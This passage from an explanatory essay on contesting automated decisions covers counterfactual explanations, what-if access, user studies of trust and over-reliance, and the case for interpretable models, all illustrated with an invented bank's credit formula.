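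Freiesleben and colleagues want organisations to disclose which data they used, so that the people affected don't have to work it out themselves. They also propose "what-if access", which would let people enter a limited number of altered files and see the model's output for each.

### Facts the model ignored

The applicant may also have a case even if every entry in her file is correct. For example, if she missed the payment only because another bank had frozen her account, the refusal may be right given the facts the model uses but wrong once someone considers why she missed the payment. Freiesleben and colleagues call facts like the frozen account overruling evidence, and compare them to the drafts and notes that a student accused of cheating might show a professor.

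A perfect model with more facts provably makes no more mistakes on average than a perfect model with fewer. This supports the principle that people should decide on all the available evidence, but real appeals don't meet the proof's conditions. The bank has no model that includes frozen accounts, so the applicant must argue that her frozen account makes her a better risk than the score suggests. The proof also assumes that the extra facts are known for everyone, whereas she will mention only the facts that help her. Someone at the bank has to judge how much weight to give her explanation.

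That person also needs the power to act on it. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a ‘moderate risk.’* (2025) describes a Louisiana law that uses a computerised score to bar thousands of prisoners from early release. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had a clean disciplinary record and had completed the courses he thought the parole board wanted, according to ProPublica. Two months before his hearing, prison officials told him by letter that his score made him ineligible for parole. The board might well have decided that he was unlikely to reoffend, given his age and health, but the law prevented it from considering the question.

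Some mistakes cannot be corrected on appeal. A lender might refuse an applicant because everything known about him suggests that he won't repay, when in fact he would have won the lottery and repaid in full. The refusal was normatively incorrect, but nobody could have shown this at the time.

### Which mistakes counterfactuals can expose

Huang and Grote examine which kinds of failure counterfactuals reveal. Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. A rejected job applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he had been white, with everything else the same, may need no further evidence to contest the decision.

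However, programs designed for recourse are unlikely to give him that counterfactual, because they look for things people can change. The bank might also prefer an explanation that makes it look good. Huang and Grote therefore argue that people should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden characteristic, even if a smaller change elsewhere would also have reversed the decision.

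Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A Black woman might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were a white man. With three characteristics that each have one alternative, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

Counterfactuals are less helpful when a generally sound pattern doesn't fit a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. He learns that his rating would be low if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the explanation seems reasonable. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

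Counterfactuals reveal errors in the data only by luck. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her how low that ratio had to be, she could calculate that hers was already lower and discover the error. A counterfactual about her savings would not reveal it. Huang and Grote would rather the bank asked her to confirm its records and reran her application if the records were wrong.

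### A second look or a reversal?

The two papers agree more than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of evidence. Huang and Grote argue that contestability requires only evidence that should trigger a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should overturn the decision. In Yaojun's case, the counterfactual could justify a review by showing him which pattern to question, but the evidence that should overturn the prediction is his diagnosis, which the model did not take into account.

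They differ over discrimination because Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave moral objections aside. A model that uses race could be epistemically correct by their definition if race helps predict repayment. Their definition therefore can't establish that a decision was acceptable. Someone who learns that a lender refused her a loan because of her race has good grounds to object even if the prediction was accurate.

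Researchers disagree about how much an odd-looking explanation reveals. Huang and Grote think that a flawed pattern in how a model treats files similar to someone's is evidence that it may be wrong about that person, while Freiesleben and colleagues consider it a very weak signal. Their own German example suggests that odd explanations are worth checking. The model that preferred the larger loan was right about only 68% of the test cases. Since 70% of the applicants in the data were good risks, the bank would have been right more often by approving everyone. The odd counterfactual couldn't show that this applicant deserved a loan, but it did point to a model that nobody should have been using.

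### Letting people choose the questions

Since no single counterfactual suits every complaint, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own. Someone who suspects a mistake in her record could enter the correct figure, and someone who suspects discrimination could change her age or ethnicity. The bank could then no longer choose only the explanations that favor it, and people wouldn't have to tell the bank why they were asking. This is close to Freiesleben and colleagues' what-if access, so the two papers largely agree on the remedy as well.

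People may not know what to ask, though. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life but can't tell which part of it matters to the doctor. People might test their most plausible suspicions first, or spread their questions over different topics such as money and age. Huang and Grote suggest that caseworkers who know the field and have seen earlier complaints could help, and that model cards could list the facts that usually matter most.

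### The price of answering

If the invented bank let its applicant see the score for each altered file, she could work out the formula from three altered files. She already knows that she scored 54. With 1,000 euros more income she would score 55, with 1,000 euros more debt 52, and without the missed payment 64. From these four scores she could calculate every weight and the starting value of 50.

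Counterfactuals can reveal a model even faster. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) study linear models, which add up weighted inputs as the bank's does. They prove that a single counterfactual can expose the exact boundary between refusal and approval if the program measures distance in a straight line, because the shortest route to approval then changes each fact in proportion to its weight. The bank's applicant would need 57 euros more income, 114 euros less debt and 0.57 fewer missed payments. With income and debt in thousands of euros, these changes have the ratio 1 to 2 to 10, as do the weights in the formula.

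If the program instead adds up the separate changes, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, copying the model can take one more counterfactual than there are inputs, or four for this bank. The proofs assume that every input can take any value, so the model would be harder to copy if the bank allowed only whole missed payments. Plain yes-or-no answers also reveal less about the model. Otto and colleagues note that people need more of these answers to copy it, and can do so only approximately. Giving only yes-or-no answers may be a reasonable compromise, since an applicant with a wrong entry in her file needs to know only whether the corrected file would pass.

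Companies may object that even this much disclosure threatens their trade secrets. One developer of software that analyses DNA evidence told American courts that showing its code to defence lawyers could ruin the business. Washington Monthly found that the developer's main rival gave defence lawyers access under court orders to keep the code confidential, and still claimed 54% of the American market.

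People might also game the system by changing their files without becoming better risks, for example by moving a debt into a relative's name. Huang and Grote point out that privileged people can do this more easily, so disclosure could increase inequality. But the risk comes mainly from questions about facts that people can manipulate. An applicant who asks the bank to remove a payment wrongly recorded as missed, or to test whether her age mattered, learns little that would help her cheat.

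Training extra models, employing caseworkers and considering people's additional evidence would all cost money. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation can't afford to support people who contest its decisions, whether it should automate those decisions may be questionable. The list of inputs that would have helped the bank's applicant costs very little by comparison, and it doesn't reveal the weights.

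## Do explanations help people understand and judge AI decisions?

An applicant can find a mistake in the bank's list of facts only if she reads and understands it. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people in this way, but the results often conflict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies gave inconsistent results on trust, usability, understanding and performance.

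Part of the confusion comes from mixing up four effects an explanation can have. It may help people understand a decision, make the decision seem fairer, and increase people's trust in the system. It may also lead to appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Reliance matters most for end users such as the bank's clerk, since the applicant has no advice to follow or ignore. An explanation can easily improve one of these outcomes while making another worse.

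### What people want when they ask why

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. He found that their questions are usually contrastive, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another, though they often don't mention the alternative. If the applicant is comparing herself with a brother who has the same income and debts but got a loan, the answer is her missed payment. If she is comparing herself with a colleague who earns the same and also missed a payment, but who owes only 4,000 euros and passed with 62 points, the answer is her debt.

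People also expect an explanation to select among the causes. A complete list would include the pass mark, the training data and the state of the economy, but someone explaining a refusal normally mentions only one or two causes. Miller adds that explaining is social, so a good explainer adjusts to what the listener already knows, and that people find causes more satisfying than statistics. Mentioning only a few causes keeps an explanation short enough to read, but it also lets the bank decide what the applicant notices.

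People are poor judges of how much they understand. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that participants felt they knew how everyday objects such as zips and bicycles worked, but became much less confident once they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that Chromik and colleagues found something similar with AI. After reading explanations of a model, people felt that they understood it, but they did badly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. Researchers therefore can't measure understanding just by asking participants whether they understood.

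### Can people predict what the model will do?

A harder test is to show people a new case and ask them to predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that, like the invented bank's, adds up weighted inputs.

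The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Some used a model based on two facts about each apartment, its floor area and number of bathrooms, and others used a model based on eight. For each model, some participants could see the weights and others saw a black box. A fifth group had no model. All the versions gave the same estimate for each apartment in the test, so any difference among the four groups with a model had to come from how the researchers presented it.

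People who saw the two-fact model's weights were best at predicting its estimates, but those who saw the eight-fact model's weights were the worst, behind even the people who saw a black box. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, which makes it weaker evidence, though the same pattern appeared in their second experiment. If this pattern holds, showing ordinary people a model's weights helps them only when the model is very small. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* mentions a related study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which longer explanations slowed people down and left them less satisfied.

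*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactuals in a similar way, comparing explanations that name a single value with explanations that give a range. With a single value, the bank's applicant would read that she would have got the loan with an income of 36,000 euros. With a range, she would read that any income of 36,000 euros or more would have been enough. Participants first saw cases with the model's prediction and an explanation, and then worked on new cases without either. Only those who had received ranges understood the model significantly better than people who had received no explanation. Their behavior also showed more trust in it.

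The result fits the mathematical argument by Günther and colleagues that one altered file reveals little about how a model treats any other file. It also gives companies reason to be cautious about relying on a single counterfactual to satisfy European law, which the CJEU suggested might be possible. In a loan study, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than explanations based on how much each fact had counted. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the test on new cases, but they support the same caution.

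Some participants in the loan study wanted to know more about how the system worked internally. One found the explanation useful but did not quite trust it because they did not know enough about "the mechanisms behind the AI". The apartment experiments suggest that showing people the mechanism might have satisfied this wish without improving their understanding.

### Does the decision seem fairer?

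Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain to judge fictional decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance, frozen bank accounts and overbooked flights. Every decision went against the person concerned. The researchers wrote four styles of explanation:

- how strongly each fact had counted for or against the person
- how much each fact would have had to differ to change the result
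- a similar person from the past and what had happened to them
- statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In one case, an insurer refuses a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The explanation based on a similar person describes Claire, an earlier customer with nearly the same age and driving habits, who had an accident the following year.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people while they worked through 15 cases each. Some participants accepted a refusal more readily if they could see what the person might have done differently. One approved of a lender that had turned a man down but told him that he would have succeeded with a higher income or a smaller loan. Participants responded much less favourably to statistical explanations. One who read that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen said, "That gives you nothing, no information you can do anything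 with". Several objected in principle to judging someone by what others had done. Participants also noticed facts that the system had ignored, such as why an earlier borrower had failed to repay, and one pointed out that he might have become terminally ill.

In the online experiment that followed, 325 people each rated whether the decisions in 12 cases were fair and deserved. Each person saw the same style of explanation throughout, or none. The differences between the cases were so large that they obscured any effect of the explanations. In a second online experiment, 65 people read about someone turned down by four companies, each of which explained its decision in a different style. This time the style affected how fair the decisions seemed. A real applicant usually gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with, so the experiment with 325 people is probably the better guide to how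 she would react. In that experiment, people also rated a statement about whether they understood the process, which again measures the feeling of understanding. The explanations were invented, so nobody could have tested how faithful they were.

René Kizilcec had already found in *How Much Information?* (2016) that the amount of detail could affect trust. In his study, 103 students in an online course graded one another's essays, and an algorithm then adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read an explanation of how the adjustment worked. But when Kizilcec also gave students the original grades and the details of the adjustment, the benefit disappeared. Many researchers concluded that a medium amount of transparency is best, especially for people who have just received bad news.

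A much larger experiment has since failed to confirm this. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, analysed the answers of 929 people in Germany, a group nearly representative of the population in age, gender and education. The participants believed they were testing an AI system with 40 others, and that it would assign them work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They stated their preferences, and the system then granted half of them at random and refused the rest. Before learning the result, one group saw a blank screen, a second read a short list of the factors the system would weigh, and a third got a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

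The amount of information made no overall difference to how fair people thought the system was, how much they trusted it, or whether they accepted its decisions. Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with a given effect and a model without it. A factor below 0.2 counted as conclusive evidence against an effect, and the factors for transparency were all 0.003 or lower. People who had not got what they wanted did not respond more favourably when they were given a short explanation. Whether people got what they wanted affected their responses far more than anything else.

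The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Kizilcec's students had received real grades for their own work, while the German participants were dividing up garden plots that they would not own. Esch and colleagues also gave people only general information before the result, so nobody learned why the system had refused a particular request. Their experiment is good evidence that a general description of a system does little for people's sense of fairness, but it did not test whether specific reasons would do more. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a more encouraging study, in which people thought automated decisions were less fair than human ones, but explanations narrowed the gap considerably.

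### Trust without information

Most of the evidence links explanations to greater trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate link between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people also felt that they understood more and trusted more when a language model had written text to go with a chart.

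Greater trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. In the 1970s, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. People agreed about as often when the reason was empty (needing to make copies) as when it was real (being in a hurry). Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea with AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals. Some got a real explanation, some got a sentence that looked like an explanation but contained no information, and some got no explanation. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones.

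The study had only 30 participants, so its result is a hint at best. Langer's own results also suggest a limit, because the empty reason stopped working when the person at the photocopier asked for a bigger favour. Someone who has lost a home may read a letter more critically than someone choosing lunch. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about judging explanations by the trust they create. The invented bank's vague letter about its advanced technology and wide range of factors is this type of explanation, and it might score well on trust.

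Meaningless explanations can also distort people's view of how accurate a system is. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 60 people in which Nourani and colleagues found that such explanations made it harder for participants to judge the system's performance.

Researchers measure people's trust in AI much more often than their reliance on it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 29 studies that measured trust and only two that measured reliance. Its definition of reliance covers whether people are willing to hand a task over to the machine, but not whether they would be right to do so.

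### Fewer appeals against court rulings

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin recently tested explanations on people with more at stake, if only in their imaginations. They asked 859 adults in Britain to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked in general, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. A press release of 10 November 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the average ratings on scales with a maximum of seven:

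| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The research appears to go back to *Explanation matters*, a 2025 workshop paper by the law professor Brian Barry on trust and procedural justice in AI-assisted judging. His Trinity College Dublin page lists the paper.

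The effects are large, but people who read an explanation still leaned slightly towards appealing. The researchers attribute the rise in trust to people feeling that the process was fair and, above all, to feeling respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Respect is valuable in itself, and a court that explains its decision treats the losing side as someone who can follow and answer an argument, as the philosophers who defend a right to explanation would want. But a letter can seem respectful whatever it contains. The general explanation of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal nearly as much as the explanation of the recommendation, although it could not have helped anyone judge whether the ruling in their own case was right.

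The press release presents fewer appeals as good news for courts, and sometimes they are. Appeals cost money and can take years, and a person who loses for good reasons is better off knowing it early. But if some of the rulings are wrong, it matters which people stop appealing.

Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings against people, of which 100 are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of the losers appeal, whether or not the court made a mistake. An explanation that merely reassures people might reduce this to 45% across the board. An explanation that gives people the facts and reasons in their own case might instead lead 80% of those with a wrong ruling to appeal, but only 30% of the rest:

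| Explanation | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against right rulings | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Reassuring | 45 | 405 | 450 |
| Informative | 80 | 270 | 350 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals. The reassuring one leaves 15 more mistakes unchallenged than no explanation does, and the informative one leaves 20 fewer. The Dublin figures can't show which kind the participants read, because they don't separate people with a good case from people without one. An experiment could show this by giving some participants a ruling based on an obvious error, such as a wrong date, and counting how many want to appeal.

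### When do people follow bad advice?

Many decisions pass through someone like the bank's clerk, who sees the model's output and could in principle overrule it. If explanations helped clerks notice the model's mistakes, applicants would benefit without having to read anything. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out how to measure this. Participants first decide alone, then see the AI's advice, and then decide again. When they and the AI disagree and one of them is right, there are four possible results:

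| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Unchanged | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changed | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Changed | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Unchanged | Incorrect self-reliance |

If a clerk agreed with the model before seeing its advice, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. When they disagree, a good explanation should make her more likely to accept the model's answer if it is right and keep her own if the model is wrong. An explanation that only makes people agree with the AI more often will increase both correct AI reliance and over-reliance.

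In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed that in earlier studies where explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, the AI was usually much better at the task than the people were. In one study, people guessing others' income level were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the AI alone reached 87.0%. Anything that persuades people to agree with a more accurate AI will improve their results in such a study, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

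Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, such as the review with its most influential words highlighted. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. Explanations made people more likely to be right when the AI was right and less likely to be right when the AI was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

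The researchers tried to prevent this by also explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People's agreement with the AI showed some signs of moving in the right direction, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Showing the AI's confidence, which is far simpler, had been about as useful as any of the explanations.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that even seeing a model's weights could make people worse at noticing its mistakes. Their test ended with two odd apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for both were much too high. Participants who could see the weights were less likely to correct these estimates than those who could not. Two further experiments suggest that people were so busy with the numbers that they overlooked how unusual the apartments were. When people made their own estimate before seeing the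 model, those who saw the weights got better at correcting its mistakes. And when the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

This suggests simple improvements for the bank. The clerk could read the file and form a view before the score appears on her screen, and the software could flag files unlike those in the training data. Neither requires a better explanation of the model. An auditor looking for a wrongly typed weight would still need to see the weights, though. The participants, by contrast, were members of the public spending a few minutes on a task, and the mistake was visible in the facts about the apartment.

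Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found conditions in which explanations reduce over-reliance. In the five experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), 731 people looked for the way out of a maze, with an AI suggesting an exit. In a hard maze, a highlighted path made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving the maze, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions. In an easy maze, the explanation made little difference because people could find the exit about as quickly themselves. People were also more careful when a correct answer earned them more money. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by it, so over-reliance is partly a choice and can change with the circumstances.

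Mazes are unusual because anyone can follow the path and see whether it leads out. A clerk can't tell from an explanation of a credit score whether the applicant will repay, but she can check whether the debts in the file match the bank statements or whether a missed payment has an innocent cause. Based on the maze experiments, explanations should help her most in catching errors like these and least in judging the prediction itself.

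Later work complicates the earlier findings but does not overturn them. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), people who used interfaces with explanations over-relied on the AI more, and their increased trust and sense of understanding partly accounted for this. However, people who scored better on an objective test of which facts mattered to the model also tended to rely on it more appropriately. This is only a correlation, and careful people may simply do well at both, but it is a good reason to measure people's actual understanding separately from how well they feel they understand.

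People can outperform a flawed model if they can find its flaws. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 participants an interpretable model with systematic errors that they could discover and allow for. The participants made significantly better predictions than the model. The kind of assistance they had with the explanations made no difference, though such a small study could easily miss a modest effect.

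Explanations could also warn decision-makers about bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, a November 2026 study of parole decisions, claims that such explanations make decisions fairer. Its 48 participants made decisions alone, with an AI, and with an AI that came with information about its bias. The researchers generated this information with random numbers instead of measuring the bias of a real system. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to such a warning, but not whether a working system could give an accurate one.

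### How to test for real understanding

Trust is the easiest of the four outcomes to improve, which may be why it is also the least informative. Perceived fairness sometimes improves, but it depends much more on whether people get what they want. Understanding improves when an explanation is short and covers more than one altered case, and reliance improves when the explanation gives people a quick way to check the answer. None of these effects is dependable enough for a bank to assume its own letter works. The bank would have to test the letter, and do more than ask readers whether they found it clear.

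The invented bank could compare at least three versions of its letter: the vague one, the detailed one listing the facts it used, and the detailed one with the formula added. It could recruit people who have recently applied for loans and give each one a short description of an imaginary applicant's life, followed by that applicant's refusal. Half of the refusals would contain a mistake, such as a missed payment that the description shows to be someone else's. The vague letter would serve as the placebo. If it does as well as the others on some measure, that measure has little to do with what the letters contain.

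Participants would then answer questions about how the score would have differed in new cases. If the applicant had the same income but fewer debts, readers of the detailed letter should know that the score would have been higher. If the applicant had earned 2,000 euros more but also owed 2,000 euros more, the formula shows that the score would have fallen to 54 + 2 − 4 = 52. People who read the detailed letter without the formula should answer that they can't tell, because the letter explains only that income raises the score and debt lowers it.

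People tend to read more into explanations than they contain. If they know what an explanation leaves out, they can ask about it. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) attributes this over-reading to the illusion of explanatory depth, and proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that covers what the first omits. For *Explanation Navigator* (2026), researchers interviewed people about three kinds of explanation and asked whether each could answer four questions. The first version of their chatbot gave people more information but did not point out that their earlier conclusion had gone beyond the explanation.

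Another way to test understanding is to have people use an explanation to make a choice. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) asked participants to pick the best of several image-recognition models, using images selected so that only people who understood the explanations could choose correctly. The bank could show its participants explanations of two lending models, one of which counts the same debt twice, and ask which model they would rather have judge them.

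The most important result would be the share of wrongly refused people who contest the bank's decision, minus the share of correctly refused people who do. In the example of the court rulings, the reassuring explanation scores zero because 45% of both groups appeal, while the informative one scores 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. The comparison would also bear on the dispute over mechanism. If people who received the formula caught no more mistakes than people who received only the facts, ordinary applicants would have little to gain from the formula, though an auditor still might.

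The bank can't plant mistakes in real customers' files, but it could send customers different versions of its letter at random and track their objections. A better letter should lead to more successful objections and fewer hopeless ones. This test would work only if the people reviewing the objections are willing to admit that the bank was wrong.

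## When does someone have to open the black box?

Somebody other than the bank's applicant may need to see the formula behind her refusal, even if it would do little for her. A wrong weight affects everyone the bank scores, and an applicant can't discover the error from her own letter alone. Some computer scientists go further and argue that decisions as important as loans or prison sentences should never depend on a model that nobody can follow.

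### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticizes the common practice of explaining a black box by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. If the simpler model matched the black box in every case, a bank could use it instead. If the two models agree about only 90% of applicants, the other 10% get a false explanation of the bank's decision, and no applicant can tell which group she is in.

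The second model can also predict the outputs well while using different facts from the first. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, the program that rated Eric Loomis. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

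This argument is strongest against approximations. A counterfactual makes a narrower claim that can be exactly true, since the bank can run the altered file through the model and see that it passes. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on circumstances outside the database.

Her main evidence is a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

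1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet its error rates on the Florida data were similar to the short list's. Its length and secrecy did not make it more accurate. Because experts designed COMPAS by hand, this comparison doesn't show that a short list can match the best machine learning model. Rudin cites other studies for that claim, in which standard and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

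CORELS looks for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of past cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

λ is the accuracy a designer would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the program is comparing a three-rule list that is wrong 30% of the time with a ten-rule list that is wrong 28% of the time. The short list scores 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 and the long one 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.38, so the program chooses the short one, which has the lower score. Finding the best of all possible lists is a very hard computing problem, but CORELS solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

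Short models also leave less room for clerical mistakes like the one in Glenn Rodríguez's file. If officials enter 1% of answers wrongly, and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers will contain at least one, compared with 3% of questionnaires with three answers. A judge who can read the whole model will also notice what it omits. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

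Rudin adds that understanding a model can make it more accurate. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, using records going back to the 1890s. The methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. The larger gains came when the team could see what a model was doing, which helped them find and correct faults in the data.

She proposes two laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

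### How much accuracy does a simple model cost?

Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She limits her claim about accuracy mainly to data with meaningful features, such as a bank's table of incomes and debts. Recent comparisons on such tables partly support her.

Much of this research concerns additive models, which give each fact its own curve and add up the results. The invented bank's formula is the simplest example, because each of its curves is a straight line. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small tables. But a bank would usually compare them with gradient boosting, which is generally more accurate than neural networks on such data. Additive models lose accuracy when the effect of one fact depends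 heavily on several others.

Simple models often perform worse than gradient boosting. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces an additive model that can use different curves for different groups of people. The model closed a median of 31% of the performance gap between ordinary additive models and XGBoost, a popular gradient-boosting program, on tasks that involve predicting categories, and 37% on tasks that involve predicting numbers. For example, if an ordinary additive model were correct for 87% of applicants and XGBoost for 90%, closing 31% of the gap would mean being correct for about 88%.

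The gap between simple models and XGBoost varies widely across datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, where 1 is perfect. The better of two traditional simple models, a weighted sum and a single decision tree, came within 0.04 of XGBoost on four of them. On the dataset with the largest gap, it scored 0.448 and XGBoost scored 0.638. A new neural network that its designers class as fully interpretable came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six of the seven.

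Some new models are only partly interpretable. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of large models trained on many tables. Each prediction becomes a weighted average of past outcomes, so a bank could see which earlier borrowers counted most in a refusal. The changed models did about as well as existing ones of the same type on 55 datasets. However, the earlier layers, which are hard to follow, still determine which borrowers count as similar.

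A bank also can't know in advance which kind of simple model will work best. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. No method was consistently best on the yes-or-no problems, such as whether a borrower will repay. Methods that aim for very short models took much longer to train. The study didn't include any black boxes, so it can't show how interpretable models compare with them.

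*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a study of 16 drug-research tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than simple ones, but only to a limited degree. A second study, in public policy, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. It also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain. This fits the experiment in which people who saw a model's eight weights predicted its estimates less accurately than people who saw a black box.

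A small loss of accuracy still affects people. If the simple model is right one percentage point less often, the bank makes ten more mistakes per thousand applicants, and some of those mistakes are refusals of people who would have repaid. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call explanations added to black boxes "fool's gold", but they accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate and want policymakers to face that trade-off openly. Rudin's weaker proposal would make this possible by requiring the bank to build a simple model and publish the accuracy of both. If the difference were tiny, the bank would have little excuse for using the black box.

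### Readable rules that make no sense

Even when people can follow an interpretable model's rules, they may not see why those rules should hold. Selbst and Barocas (2018) call such a model nonintuitive in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*. They distinguish it from an inscrutable model, whose rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to work through.

A model is easier to follow when it has few inputs and its output changes steadily as an input changes, always in the same direction and without sudden jumps. A person can then work out in her head what would happen to a new case. The invented bank's formula has all these properties, at least until the pass mark turns the score into a yes or no.

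Suppose the bank now subtracts five points from the score of anyone who applies between midnight and 6 a.m., because people who applied then repaid less often. The formula is as easy to calculate as before, but the applicant has no idea what the time of day has to do with her loan. People can invent reasons to consider night applicants risky or safe. They may be desperate for money, or they may be nurses coming off a shift.

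Selbst and Barocas think people usually judge a model by checking its rules against intuition. This works for rules that are obviously sensible or obviously unacceptable, but not for rules that are merely strange. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed. Insisting on causes instead of correlations wouldn't solve the problem, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising.

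To judge a strange rule, people need records of how the developers built the model, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under, because the formula doesn't contain this information. For the night-time rule, the bank should be able to show whether it tested the effect on shift workers and how much accuracy it would lose by dropping the rule.

CORELS's list has a similar weakness. Its first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no criminal record. The list includes no justification for treating him this way, but anyone who reads it can see the rule and object. If COMPAS treated young men the same way, they would have trouble finding out.

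### Explanations in a dispute

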